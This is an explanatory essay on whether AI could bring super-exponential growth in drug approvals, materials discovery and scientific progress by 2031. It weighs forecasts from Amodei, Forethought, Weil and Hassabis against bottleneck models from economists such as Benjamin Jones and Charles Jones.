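# Super-exponential growth in scientific discovery and product creation from AI: what a five-year forecast would require

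## What super-exponential growth would mean for discoveries and products

Super-exponential growth is growth at a rate that keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. It matters to AI forecasts because some leaders of AI companies expect AI to pack decades of science into about five years, which for a forecast made in December 2026 means by the end of 2031. Many economists and forecasters expect new medicines and materials to come far more slowly. The two groups disagree about how long clinical trials have to take, among other things. They also misunderstand each other, because a faster pace is a different claim from a pace that keeps getting faster, and because "science" can mean a list of predicted molecules or a drug in a pharmacy.

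### Growth rates and doubling times

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. If a regulator approves 50 new drugs this year and five more each year than the year before, it will approve 75 five years from now, and the growth rate (the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year) will have fallen from 10% to about 7%. Exponential growth keeps the rate fixed. At a rate *r*, a quantity doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*) years, which is 7.3 years at 10%. Under super-exponential growth, *r* rises over time, so the doubling time shrinks.

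An invented example makes the difference easier to see. Start from 50 new drugs in a base year and follow three paths:

| Year | Steady 10% growth | Growth of 10, 20, 40, 80, then 160% | One-off fivefold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 250 |
| 2 | 61 | 66 | 250 |
| 3 | 67 | 92 | 250 |
| 4 | 73 | 166 | 250 |
| 5 | 81 | 432 | 250 |

The accelerating path is hard to tell from the steady one for the first two years (66 drugs against 61), but by year five its doubling time has dropped below nine months.

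While at OpenAI, Kevin Weil claimed that AI could deliver 25 years of science in five. At the old pace, 25 years would yield 1,250 drugs, the same number the one-off speed-up produces in five. On that path, annual output grows 400% in year one and then stays flat. The accelerating path yields fewer drugs over the same five years, about 810, but if its growth rate doubled again, to 320%, it would produce some 1,800 drugs in year six, compared with 250 on the one-off path. So "25 years in five" describes a one-off speed-up, unless the person making the claim adds that the pace will keep rising. A fivefold speed-up would still be an enormous change in medicine.

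Start and end points alone cannot show whether growth is exponential or super-exponential. Somebody who saw only 50 drugs in the base year and 250 in year five would compute growth of 38% a year and might take it for ordinary exponential growth. Several yearly figures are needed to check whether the percentage rise keeps getting bigger. Something must also cause that acceleration, and the usual candidate is a feedback loop in which AI improves the research that produces better AI, or discoveries raise the rate of later discoveries.

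### What gets counted

This arithmetic works on any quantity, which causes much of the confusion, because at least four different quantities are called scientific progress. The first is ideas or predictions, such as hypotheses, proposed molecules and computed crystal structures. The second is discoveries that someone has confirmed by experiment, by making the compound and measuring it. The third is approved or manufactured products. The fourth is products in wide use, such as drugs that patients take and materials that factories order by the tonne.

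The number of predictions can surge most easily because making them takes little more than computing time. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) quotes a Microsoft blog post about a team that used AI to search for candidates. Supercomputing alone would have let the team consider perhaps 1,000 candidates, but with AI screening first, it could consider 32.5 million in 80 hours. This is a more than thirty-thousandfold gain in candidates considered, but not in things made. The number of papers has grown far more slowly. Bianchini and colleagues searched for 203 AI-related keywords and found roughly 40,000 AI publications in 2000 and more than 600,000 in 2024. That is growth of about 12% a year, which doubles the number about every six years. This is fast, but a 24-year average is not evidence that the growth rate was rising.

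A surge in predictions can fail to carry through to products when a later stage cannot handle the extra load. A high failure rate alone does not cause this, because if a constant share of candidates survives each stage, ten times as many going in still means ten times as many coming out, only later. But a laboratory that can synthesise only 1,000 compounds a year will synthesise 1,000 whether software proposes ten thousand or ten million. Synthesis is then the weak link, a necessary step that stays slow or scarce and so limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

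Better software can still help that laboratory choose the 1,000 compounds more wisely. If 2% of its compounds used to work and 10% do now, its output has risen fivefold. But a success rate cannot pass 100%, so better choices could raise output at most fiftyfold. Improved selection therefore looks much more like a one-off speed-up than super-exponential growth, unless the laboratory's capacity grows too. The extra candidates may also be worse, or near-copies of each other, if they scored well because of the software's errors.

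### The path of a drug and the path of a material

Drug development begins with a target, usually a protein in the body or in a germ, whose activity the drug is meant to change. Chemists repeatedly design, synthesise and test molecules until they find one, called the candidate, that is potent enough, acceptably safe, behaves well in the body and is practical to manufacture. With the regulator's permission, the developer then tests the candidate in people in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests for first signs of benefit, and Phase III tests for benefit in large groups. The developer then submits the results for review, and approval allows the drug to be sold.

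A personal newsletter essay, *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, puts drug development at 10 to 15 years on average, and gives pass rates for 2023 of about 47% from Phase I to Phase II, 28% from Phase II to Phase III and 55% from Phase III to approval. At those rates, about seven of every hundred candidates that enter trials are approved. As in the laboratory, a higher success rate can raise output only up to a limit. If the number of trials stayed fixed and every candidate succeeded, approvals would rise about fourteenfold and then stop rising. The essay concludes that nobody should expect a sudden increase in the number of drugs within a decade, because AI companies work mostly on the stages before human trials, and those stages account for about a third of the time and cost. This is one writer's argument, but the companies' focus on those early stages does constrain any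 five-year forecast.

New materials have no equivalent of the three phases, and the route varies considerably by industry. When the search is led by computer, software proposes a composition and atomic structure and calculates whether the material would be stable. Chemists then try to synthesise it, which may fail even if the calculation was right, because a stable compound may have no practical recipe. They check that they have made the intended structure and test properties such as conductivity or strength over repeated use. Scale-up means producing tonnes instead of grams, at a purity and price that buyers will accept. In the last stage, qualification, the buyer (and in fields like aviation a regulator) establishes that material from the production line performs reliably in the finished product. Even if a battery maker likes a sample, it still has to find out how cells made with the material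 age.

### Where the counts stand in 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps the most convenient count of approved drugs. It calls a drug novel if its active ingredient had never been approved in the United States. According to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the agency's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, or 58 including those from its separate centre for biological products. The drug centre averaged about 47 a year from 2016 to 2025, compared with 38 a year since 2007, so the invented base of 50 was close to the recent average.

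The total for 2026 will be higher. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) had 46 entries on 9 October. Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), a third-party tracker that its publisher reconciles with the agency's list, had 57 by 24 November. The record is 59 approvals, set in 2018.

The rise from 46 to 57 approvals is probably not a sign of acceleration. It is a 24% increase with a month to go, but approvals rose by 46% in 2023, from 37 to 54, and then fell two years running. They also more than doubled between 2016 and 2017, from 22 to 46. Swings of this size reflect the timing of applications and, in part, the state of the agency. In BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026), the regulatory consultant Steven Grossman describes approvals as "lagging indicators" of how well the FDA has been working. One good year is weak evidence of acceleration,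 but 432 approvals in a year, the end of the accelerating path above, would be more than seven times the record and far outside these swings.

Approval also doesn't guarantee wide use. Half of the novel drugs approved in 2025 were designated for rare diseases, which in the United States means diseases with fewer than 200,000 patients. Such a drug may matter immensely to the people who take it but barely change national health statistics. Scannell, writing for the OECD, adds that most new drugs offer only marginal clinical gains and earn little. Doubling the number of new drugs could therefore double the benefit or increase it by much less.

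For materials, the nearest thing to a register of confirmed discoveries is the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, maintained by the German information institute FIZ Karlsruhe. It aims to hold nearly every inorganic crystal structure published since 1913. FIZ Karlsruhe's *About ICSD* reports 327,833 entries in the second release of 2025, of which 35,221 are theoretical and 292,612 are experimental. The experimental entries include 51,460 metal-organic structures. Atomic positions are fully determined in 265,181 of the experimental entries, and the editors derived the positions in the rest from known structure types. Users can search the theoretical entries separately, and the database marks whether each calculation predicts a crystal that nobody has made or refines one that already exists.

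The Cambridge Structural Database, which covers organic and metal-organic crystals, is larger. CCDC's *CSD Entries* (2026) reports that it held 1,431,347 structures of 1,274,034 different compounds on 1 January 2026.

Each entry in these totals is a published structure, not necessarily a new material. The inorganic database has 4,105 entries for pure elements, though only a little over a hundred elements are known. A material can also have an entry without being manufactured. The 35,221 theoretical structures are a poor guide to how many predictions exist, because the editors include only calculations from peer-reviewed journals that meet their standards.

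A running total can hardly help going up, so the thing to watch is the yearly addition. FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD News* gave 281,626 structures in April 2023 and 299,045 a year later. The later notices in FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD News* give 318,901 at the end of March 2025 and 335,032 in April 2026. The gains were therefore about 17,400, then 19,900, then 16,100. That is close to linear growth, at 5 to 7% of the total a year, and there is no acceleration in it so far. (Editors need time to process what journals publish, so a very recent surge in laboratories might not show yet.)

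### More research, but not proportionally more results

A forecaster who starts from these baselines might assume that steady output takes steady effort, and that any extra research which AI supplies would come on top. The best-known evidence points the other way. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined a range of industries, products and firms and found research effort rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. In an earlier working paper under the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) set out the accounting behind this:

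growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Computer chips are the clearest case in Bloom and colleagues' study. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a steady growth rate of around 35% a year. Maintaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by about 6.8% a year. In medicine, measured by the fall in deaths from cancer and heart disease, research productivity has declined at a rate similar to the 5% a year they found for crop yields. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has stayed flat or slipped, so research productivity is down by a factor of 41.

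Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand is the same amount of progress as going from a billion to two billion. In absolute terms, a chip researcher today adds vastly more transistors than one in 1971 did. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, but that is the right question for a forecast of super-exponential growth.

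If AI overnight supplied the equivalent of five times the present number of researchers, growth would run at five times its old rate, then decline as research productivity kept falling. For the growth rate to keep rising, effective research effort has to grow faster than productivity shrinks, every year. In semiconductors, adding 7% more researchers a year only kept growth steady at 35%. The required increase in effort could also get larger. Bloom and colleagues suspect that productivity in semiconductors fell so fast because the industry expanded its research so fast. If easy discoveries run out with the amount of searching rather than with time, a fivefold increase in searching would use them up sooner.

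The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending has halved about every nine years for seventy years, according to the newsletter essay. This trend is called Eroom's Law, which is Moore's Law with "Moore" spelled backwards. At that pace, the industry has to double its spending every nine years to keep approvals constant. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review that drew on the 200 largest drug firms and more than 80,000 trials, puts the cost at over $3.5 billion per novel drug, but reports that the decline has recently levelled off. Scannell warns that a few huge successes distort averages, and that studies tend to pick firms that have just had one. Even so, he finds that productivity is falling on a diverse range of measures.

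*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to Bloom and colleagues. It tracks the patents of all US firms over 45 years and examines two steps separately, from research spending to ideas and from ideas to growth. Patents per unit of research input rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also saw faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. However, firms' growth after accounting for patents declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay for general readers, makes the related argument that markets have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity.

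Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms can learn to file more of them for the same invention, but their steady link with growth makes it less likely that the increase is all extra filings. The dispute is also narrower than the papers' titles suggest, since Clancy's short review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable consensus about what the data show. If Bloom and colleagues are right, a forecast of faster growth from AI requires AI to outpace the depletion of ideas. But if a shortage of ideas was never what held back growth, as Fort and colleagues argue, many more ideas from AI would not by themselves restore it.

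Researchers have also studied whether new work displaces old work as much as it used to. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 105 studies in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* and report that the evidence mostly points to a decline. Some of these researchers also wrote the 2023 paper that made the claim famous. A 2026 critique in *Nature*, announced by its authors' university in Brussels (VUB, 2026), attributes part of the measured decline to errors in the data. Disruptiveness doesn't measure the number of discoveries, so this research is only loosely relevant to the five-year forecast.

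AI research offers a closer test, because it has had several breakthroughs in quick succession. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.2 million computer-science papers. They treated each noun that caught on in the abstracts as an idea, and counted it as in use until papers dropped it. After each breakthrough, the number of ideas in use rose sharply, levelled off and then fell. The fall was modest after AlexNet, the image-recognition system of 2012, and severe after the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. They found the same cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In its early years, such a curve can be mistaken for runaway growth. Nouns are a crude measure, because a field can do good work for a long time in its old vocabulary,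 and Lu and colleagues consider the years since 2022 too few to say whether language models will follow the same course.

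## The case that five years could be enough

People who expect decades of scientific progress within a few years can accept that ideas are getting harder to find. They expect AI to add enough research to more than offset the rising difficulty for a while. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that AI will let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

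### Amodei's compressed century

The prediction is about what Amodei calls powerful AI, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work on a task for days or weeks without help, and can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

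He doesn't think such a country would solve everything at once. Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour, meaning the extra output from one more worker, and Amodei wants people to ask the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. When intelligence is plentiful, something else becomes scarce, and he lists five candidates:

- Cells, animals and machines run at their own speed, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones.
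- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and ethical limits restrict what people can do.
- Physical laws restrict everybody.

Amodei expects these limits, except for physical law, to constrain progress heavily at first and less over time. AI might develop a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment, build an instrument that collects the missing data, or help improve how trials work. His forecast therefore depends on how quickly AI can get around the other limits, and he admits that his estimate of that speed is a guess.

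His forecast covers products in wide use as well as discoveries. It includes preventing Alzheimer's disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan. For cancer, he extrapolates from death rates that have fallen about 2% a year and suggests that reductions of 95% or more are possible. But at 2% a year, the death rate would fall 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take nearly 150 years to fall 95%. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which laboratory research can't speed up. His cancer forecast therefore requires more than a compressed century of progress.

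### What has to be true

Amodei assumes abundant expert-level AI and leaves for another essay whether and when it will exist. He argues that it would act as a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, directs the people or robots who run them, and invents new methods, as well as analysing data. Many biologists instead think of AI as a tool for analysing data, which can't help much if the data are poor.

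His argument depends most on new methods. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a better way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing and CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. He thinks that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and gives three reasons. First, the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Second, many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Third, successful projects have often been small and unfashionable, so a lack of money didn't hold these discoveries back.

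These reasons are suggestive, but they all rely on hindsight. CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity because it worked, and nobody keeps a list of the equally odd bacterial sequences that led nowhere. Biologists also spent part of those 25 years running experiments to find out what CRISPR did in bacteria. A scientist who makes one famous discovery gets more money and better students, which would help produce a second even if the first had been lucky. Developing a treatment from a tool can also take years. The first CRISPR therapy won US approval in December 2023, eleven years after a 2012 paper introduced the editing method. Tools that multiply later discoveries are the closest thing in Amodei's essay to a feedback loop within science, but at that speed the loop wouldn't complete one cycle by 2031.

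His argument also requires many projects to run in parallel. He argues that perhaps most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so a million virtual biologists could pursue hundreds at once. Experiments within each project still happen in sequence, which is why he expects a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one.

Running more projects requires more experiments, better ones, or both. Choosing better experiments can raise output only so far, so the fast view also depends on automated laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Google DeepMind announced that it would open one in Britain in 2026, and expected its robots to make and test hundreds of materials a day. A laboratory that handled 300 a day would get through about 110,000 a year. That is about 110 times as many as a laboratory that handles 1,000 a year, but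 it is a one-off speed-up unless more laboratories are built at a rising rate.

Finally, institutions have to adapt, and Amodei's argument that they could is stronger than some critics allow. He blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the benefit needs about a quarter as many. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious, and he cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which took nine months. If AI produced drugs that worked that well, he thinks about a year from start to finish would be realistic. However, regulators first authorized those vaccines under emergency rules. The trials also produced results within months because so many people were catching the virus, and a trial of whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's could not finish that quickly.

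### Forethought's century in a decade

Amodei offers his tenfold figure as a guess. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper Will MacAskill co-wrote for the research organisation Forethought, calculates a similar figure for technology in general. The calculation starts from the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before, so AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year.

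AI's share of research is tiny at first, so this growth barely affects total research effort until AI does as much of the thinking as all human researchers combined. After that, total effort grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

The model includes two kinds of diminishing returns: ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way. With both, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade. A rough check gives a similar figure of 500. Effort that grows 4% a year multiplies about 50-fold in a century, and if all that growth only kept progress steady, research at the end of the century is about 50 times as hard. Doing it at ten times the pace requires another tenfold increase in effort.

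In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the paper raises the required increase to 10,000-fold, but the projected increase is still a thousand times larger. (The text here gives the conservative projection as ten billion-fold, while the paper's own table gives ten million. The conclusion holds with either number.) The paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

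The allowance for experiments is the most doubtful part of the calculation, because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. There are good reasons to think that it partly can. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments, reanalyze old data, and in some fields replace experiments with simulations. But if an experiment is a true weak link, no amount of extra thinking will make it finish sooner.

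The paper's second answer is that progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth even if medicine didn't advance. Forethought expects drug development to be one of the areas that speed up less. People often cite Amodei and Forethought together, but they disagree about medicine, where Amodei expects the largest benefits. Forethought's average can't be used to forecast how many drugs will reach patients by 2031.

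### Weil's 25 years and Hassabis's end of disease

Kevin Weil's version is the shortest and the only one that gives a date. Weil, who then ran the OpenAI for Science group, said at a conference on 3 February 2026 that if AI could deliver the next 25 years of science in five, the world would have the science and technology of 2050 in 2030. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, called the claim extraordinary, but the "if" makes it closer to a goal. OpenAI had used the same words in announcing an earlier event, and called them an ambition.

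As evidence, Weil cited several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had helped solve. Terence Tao, who checked the solutions, described such problems as the lowest-hanging fruit. OpenAI has since claimed a much harder result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But proving a theorem doesn't require laboratories, factories or patients, so even a series of impressive proofs is weak evidence about the technology of 2050.

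Weil's tone has changed more than his view. The month before the speech, after OpenAI executives had to delete false claims about GPT-5's mathematics, he described the model as a sparring partner rather than an oracle, according to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. He still expected 2026 to be the breakthrough year for AI in science. On 17 April he announced that he was leaving OpenAI (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company*, 2026). OpenAI said it was moving the science group's work into the teams that build its models and products (Quartz, 2026), which could mean that science had become central to the company or that it no longer merited a separate group. In June, Weil was still promoting AI-driven science in a16z's talk *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (2026).

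Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company. In eWeek's *‘Solving All Disease’ Using AI is the Mission of Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs*, from 2025, he gave the company's mission as "one day solving all disease". In interviews that year he was bolder. He said the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade or so, and that AI's impact could be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and arrive perhaps ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, ten times faster means about a decade, so neither remark is a forecast for five years. He stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, but kept the mission. In November he was again promising to "Solve All Disease", according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?*

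### When the clock starts

| Claim | When the clock starts | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 | When powerful AI exists | About 10 times normal |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*: a century of technology in a decade | When AI matches all human research effort | At least 10 times normal |
| Weil: 25 years of science in five | About 2025 | 5 times normal |
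| Hassabis: an end to all disease | 2025, in his interviews; the company's mission has no date | None given |

The five to ten years in Amodei's forecast begin when powerful AI arrives, though the forecast is often quoted as if they began on the day he published it. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. On that aggressive timeline, he expected his list of cures between 2031 and 2036, 7 to 12 years after he wrote. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he again wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further, and used 2027 for an imagined arrival. A start in 2027 would put the cures between 2032 and 2037, so even the earliest date falls just outside a forecast that ends in 2031.

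A five-year forecast could still cover the beginning of the acceleration. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027 and biology immediately advanced at ten times its usual speed, the four years to the end of 2031 would yield 40 years of progress. But Amodei expects the other limits to hold AI back most at the start, so by his reasoning 40 is too high.

Forethought's timeline is less precise. In its paper, Forethought considers it likely that AI will match human research effort within two decades of 2025, and possible that this will happen within a few years. Forethought wrote in its newsletter summary that the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out". Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect nothing unusual by 2031.

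Weil's forecast is the only one whose five years have certainly begun, and it is already behind schedule. In 2026, neither new drug approvals nor additions to the main database of inorganic crystals came close to rising fivefold. These counts lag behind laboratory work, so they can't rule out a surge that hasn't shown up yet. But if science advanced at its normal pace in 2026, the remaining 24 years of progress would have to fit into the four years to the end of 2030, at six times the normal pace.

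These claims also describe less acceleration than they may seem to. Weil's is a one-off speed-up, and Amodei's is mostly one too, with a gradual start. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Since 1,000 years in ten also averages 100 a year, the two positions are consistent only if progress is slow in the early years and much faster later. The pace would then rise for a time, but he doesn't expect it to rise indefinitely. He thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will affect science less than people imagine, because experiments and institutions will set the limit by then.

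In Forethought's model, if research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at a steady rate too, however fast effort grows. Technological growth can keep accelerating only if the growth of research effort also accelerates, which could happen if AI improved its own software fast enough. Forethought gives this roughly even odds and expects the process to level off eventually.

### What the companies are staking

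Isomorphic Labs has raised the most money on the promise of faster drug discovery. It announced a $5 billion round on 17 November 2026, six months after one of $2.1 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C* called it the industry's largest private fundraise ever and put the company's total at no less than $7.7 billion. Isomorphic reports encouraging preclinical results in cancer and immune disease but has not disclosed any drug in human trials. UA.News' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion for AI drug development* cites a count by the data firm Dealroom that puts funding for drug-discovery start-ups at a record $23.2 billion in 2026.

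Anthropic made a smaller bet in April, when it bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old start-up with fewer than ten employees, for about $400 million in shares. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* (2026) attributes the price to an anonymous source, and The Decoder's *Anthropic drops 400 million in shares on an eight-month-old AI pharma startup* reports that both companies declined to comment. If that price is correct, Anthropic paid more than $40 million per employee, though Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push*, calculated that the deal cost only about 0.1% of the company's value at the time. In September, The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic had quietly built a laboratory for physical experiments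 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio in October on undisclosed terms. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI acquires Orchestra Bio to boost AI in drug development research*, Orchestra's software tracks the many studies and suppliers in a drug programme and works out, for example, which trials a failed manufacturing batch will delay. Both companies are therefore spending money on experiments and coordination, the slow parts of the process. That fits Amodei's view that these are the limits to work on, but it doesn't show that anyone has overcome them.

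The same goes for the size of the investments. In May Isomorphic Labs described its new funding as "further validation" of its technology, but the funding shows that investors expected to make money. They could be right even if science advances by far less than 25 years in five. At the industry's average of over $3.5 billion per new drug, including failures, the $7.7 billion that Isomorphic has raised would pay for about two drugs. If its software let it develop four for the same money, investors might do very well, but the number of new medicines each year would hardly change.

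## The case that the slowest steps will hold growth back for decades

Many economists think the work AI can't do will determine how fast science and the economy grow, however capable AI becomes. They model research as a set of tasks that are all necessary, and calculate what happens when AI becomes very good at some of them.

### Steps done one after another

Suppose a research project takes ten months, and AI can do eight months' worth of the work ten times faster. Those eight months shrink to 0.8, the other two stay as they were, and the project takes 2.8 months. It runs about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster:

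speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If the AI is infinitely fast, *s*/*k* is zero and the speed-up is 1/(1 − *s*), which is 5 when *s* is 0.8. Going from ten times human speed to infinite speed raises the speed-up only from 3.6 to 5. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. *s* is a share of the time the work took before AI, so a single task that takes a year counts for more than fifty that take an hour each.

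Solving the formula for *s* gives the share of the work that AI must take over to reach a given speed-up:

| Speed-up wanted | AI infinitely fast | AI 100 times faster | AI 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 96% | Impossible |

These targets span Amodei's forecast for biology, from 50 years of progress in ten years (a fivefold speed-up) to 100 years in five (a twentyfold one). Reaching the top of his range would require AI to take over, or find a way around, steps that account for at least 95% of the time biological research now takes.

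Each further doubling of the pace of research requires halving the share of the work that is still slow, from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If that share halved every three years, the pace would double every three years, which is exponential growth. Super-exponential growth would require the halvings to come faster and faster. If some part of the work never speeds up, the pace eventually stops growing.

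The formula is about how long one project takes, not how many a field can run at once.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

A laboratory that saves money on some tasks can spend it on others. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes this in a more general model. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that the effect of AI on any field depends on three things: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. His starting point is an equation for progress:

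Ż = ζ Z^φ [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the research is trying to improve, such as the efficiency of solar cells or survival with a heart condition, and Ż is the rate at which it improves. r(j) is the output at task j, and the integral runs over all the tasks. ζ is a scaling constant. Past progress makes further progress easier if φ is above zero and harder if it is below zero.

The parameter θ determines how much weak tasks limit the overall result. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so the weakest tasks pull the result down. If θ were 1, the tasks would combine as an ordinary average, and strong performance on one could make up for weak performance on another. At θ = −1 they combine as a harmonic mean, which stays low if performance is low on any large share of the tasks, and as θ approaches minus infinity only the worst task matters.

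He then assumes that the laboratory has a fixed budget and always spends it where it helps most. If machines get better and also take over tasks from people, the rate of progress initially rises by this factor:

speed-up = [λ^(−b) · sₓ · (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − sₓ)]^(−1/b)

- γ is the share of research tasks that machines perform at the start.
- sₓ is the share of the research budget that goes to machines and other non-labour costs at the start.
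- λ is the number of times more productive the machines become.
- ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards.
- b is θ/(θ − 1), which equals ½ when θ is −1.

Jones's main examples use θ = −1. He sets sₓ at one third because wages make up about two thirds of research spending in rich countries. Where γ matters, he sets γ at one half.

| What changes | Speed-up |
|---|---|
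| Machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do | 2.25 |
| Machines become infinitely productive at half of what they already do | 1.44 |
| Machines take over every human task but are no more productive than now | 2.25 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

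Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold speed-up. To achieve that, machines must take over about half of what human researchers do now, no matter how intelligent the machines are. If they take over 80%, they need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. Jones's answer to Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence is therefore that they are low until AI can do most of the tasks.

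The multiple of 225 requires every research machine to become infinitely productive, including the microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings that better software doesn't improve. Benjamin Jones warns that these put such multiples further out of reach. Combining his formulas shows that if half of what machines do now stays as it is, the 225 falls to about 18. With that half unchanged, the limit would be 36 even if AI took over every human task.

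Jones's speed-ups are still larger than those from the formula for steps in sequence. If a third of the work becomes instantaneous, that formula gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25 because the laboratory spends the money saved on the remaining tasks, which then also go 1.5 times faster. On his assumptions, a tenfold speed-up requires infinitely productive machines to do about 68% of the work, compared with 90% under the sequential formula. Which figure is right depends on whether extra spending can speed up the remaining tasks. Hiring more chemists shortens a queue of compounds waiting for synthesis, but it can't shorten a two-year test of battery ageing to one year.

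The evidence for θ = −1 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found θ below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. But they estimated it from differences between the people on research teams, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is a good argument against expecting one superb tool to transform a field, but a much weaker one against expecting that from a tool that could do most of an economist's job.

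The multiples describe only the initial effect of better AI. If discoveries get harder as a field advances, as Bloom and colleagues found, the boost to the growth rate fades. But even a modest boost would have a large effect if it lasted. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, roughly the 1.44-fold case, living standards after 150 years would be 50 times their starting level.

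### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the US economy. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They set σ to 0.3, equivalent to a θ of about −2.3, so bottlenecks are stronger in their model than in Benjamin Jones's.

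The history of computers is one reason to think that σ is low. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. The share fell because computing became so much cheaper, even though the economy uses vastly more of it. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have shifted more of their spending towards it.

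Now suppose that software became infinitely productive overnight. If a set of tasks accounts for a share *s* of GDP and everything else stays the same, output rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

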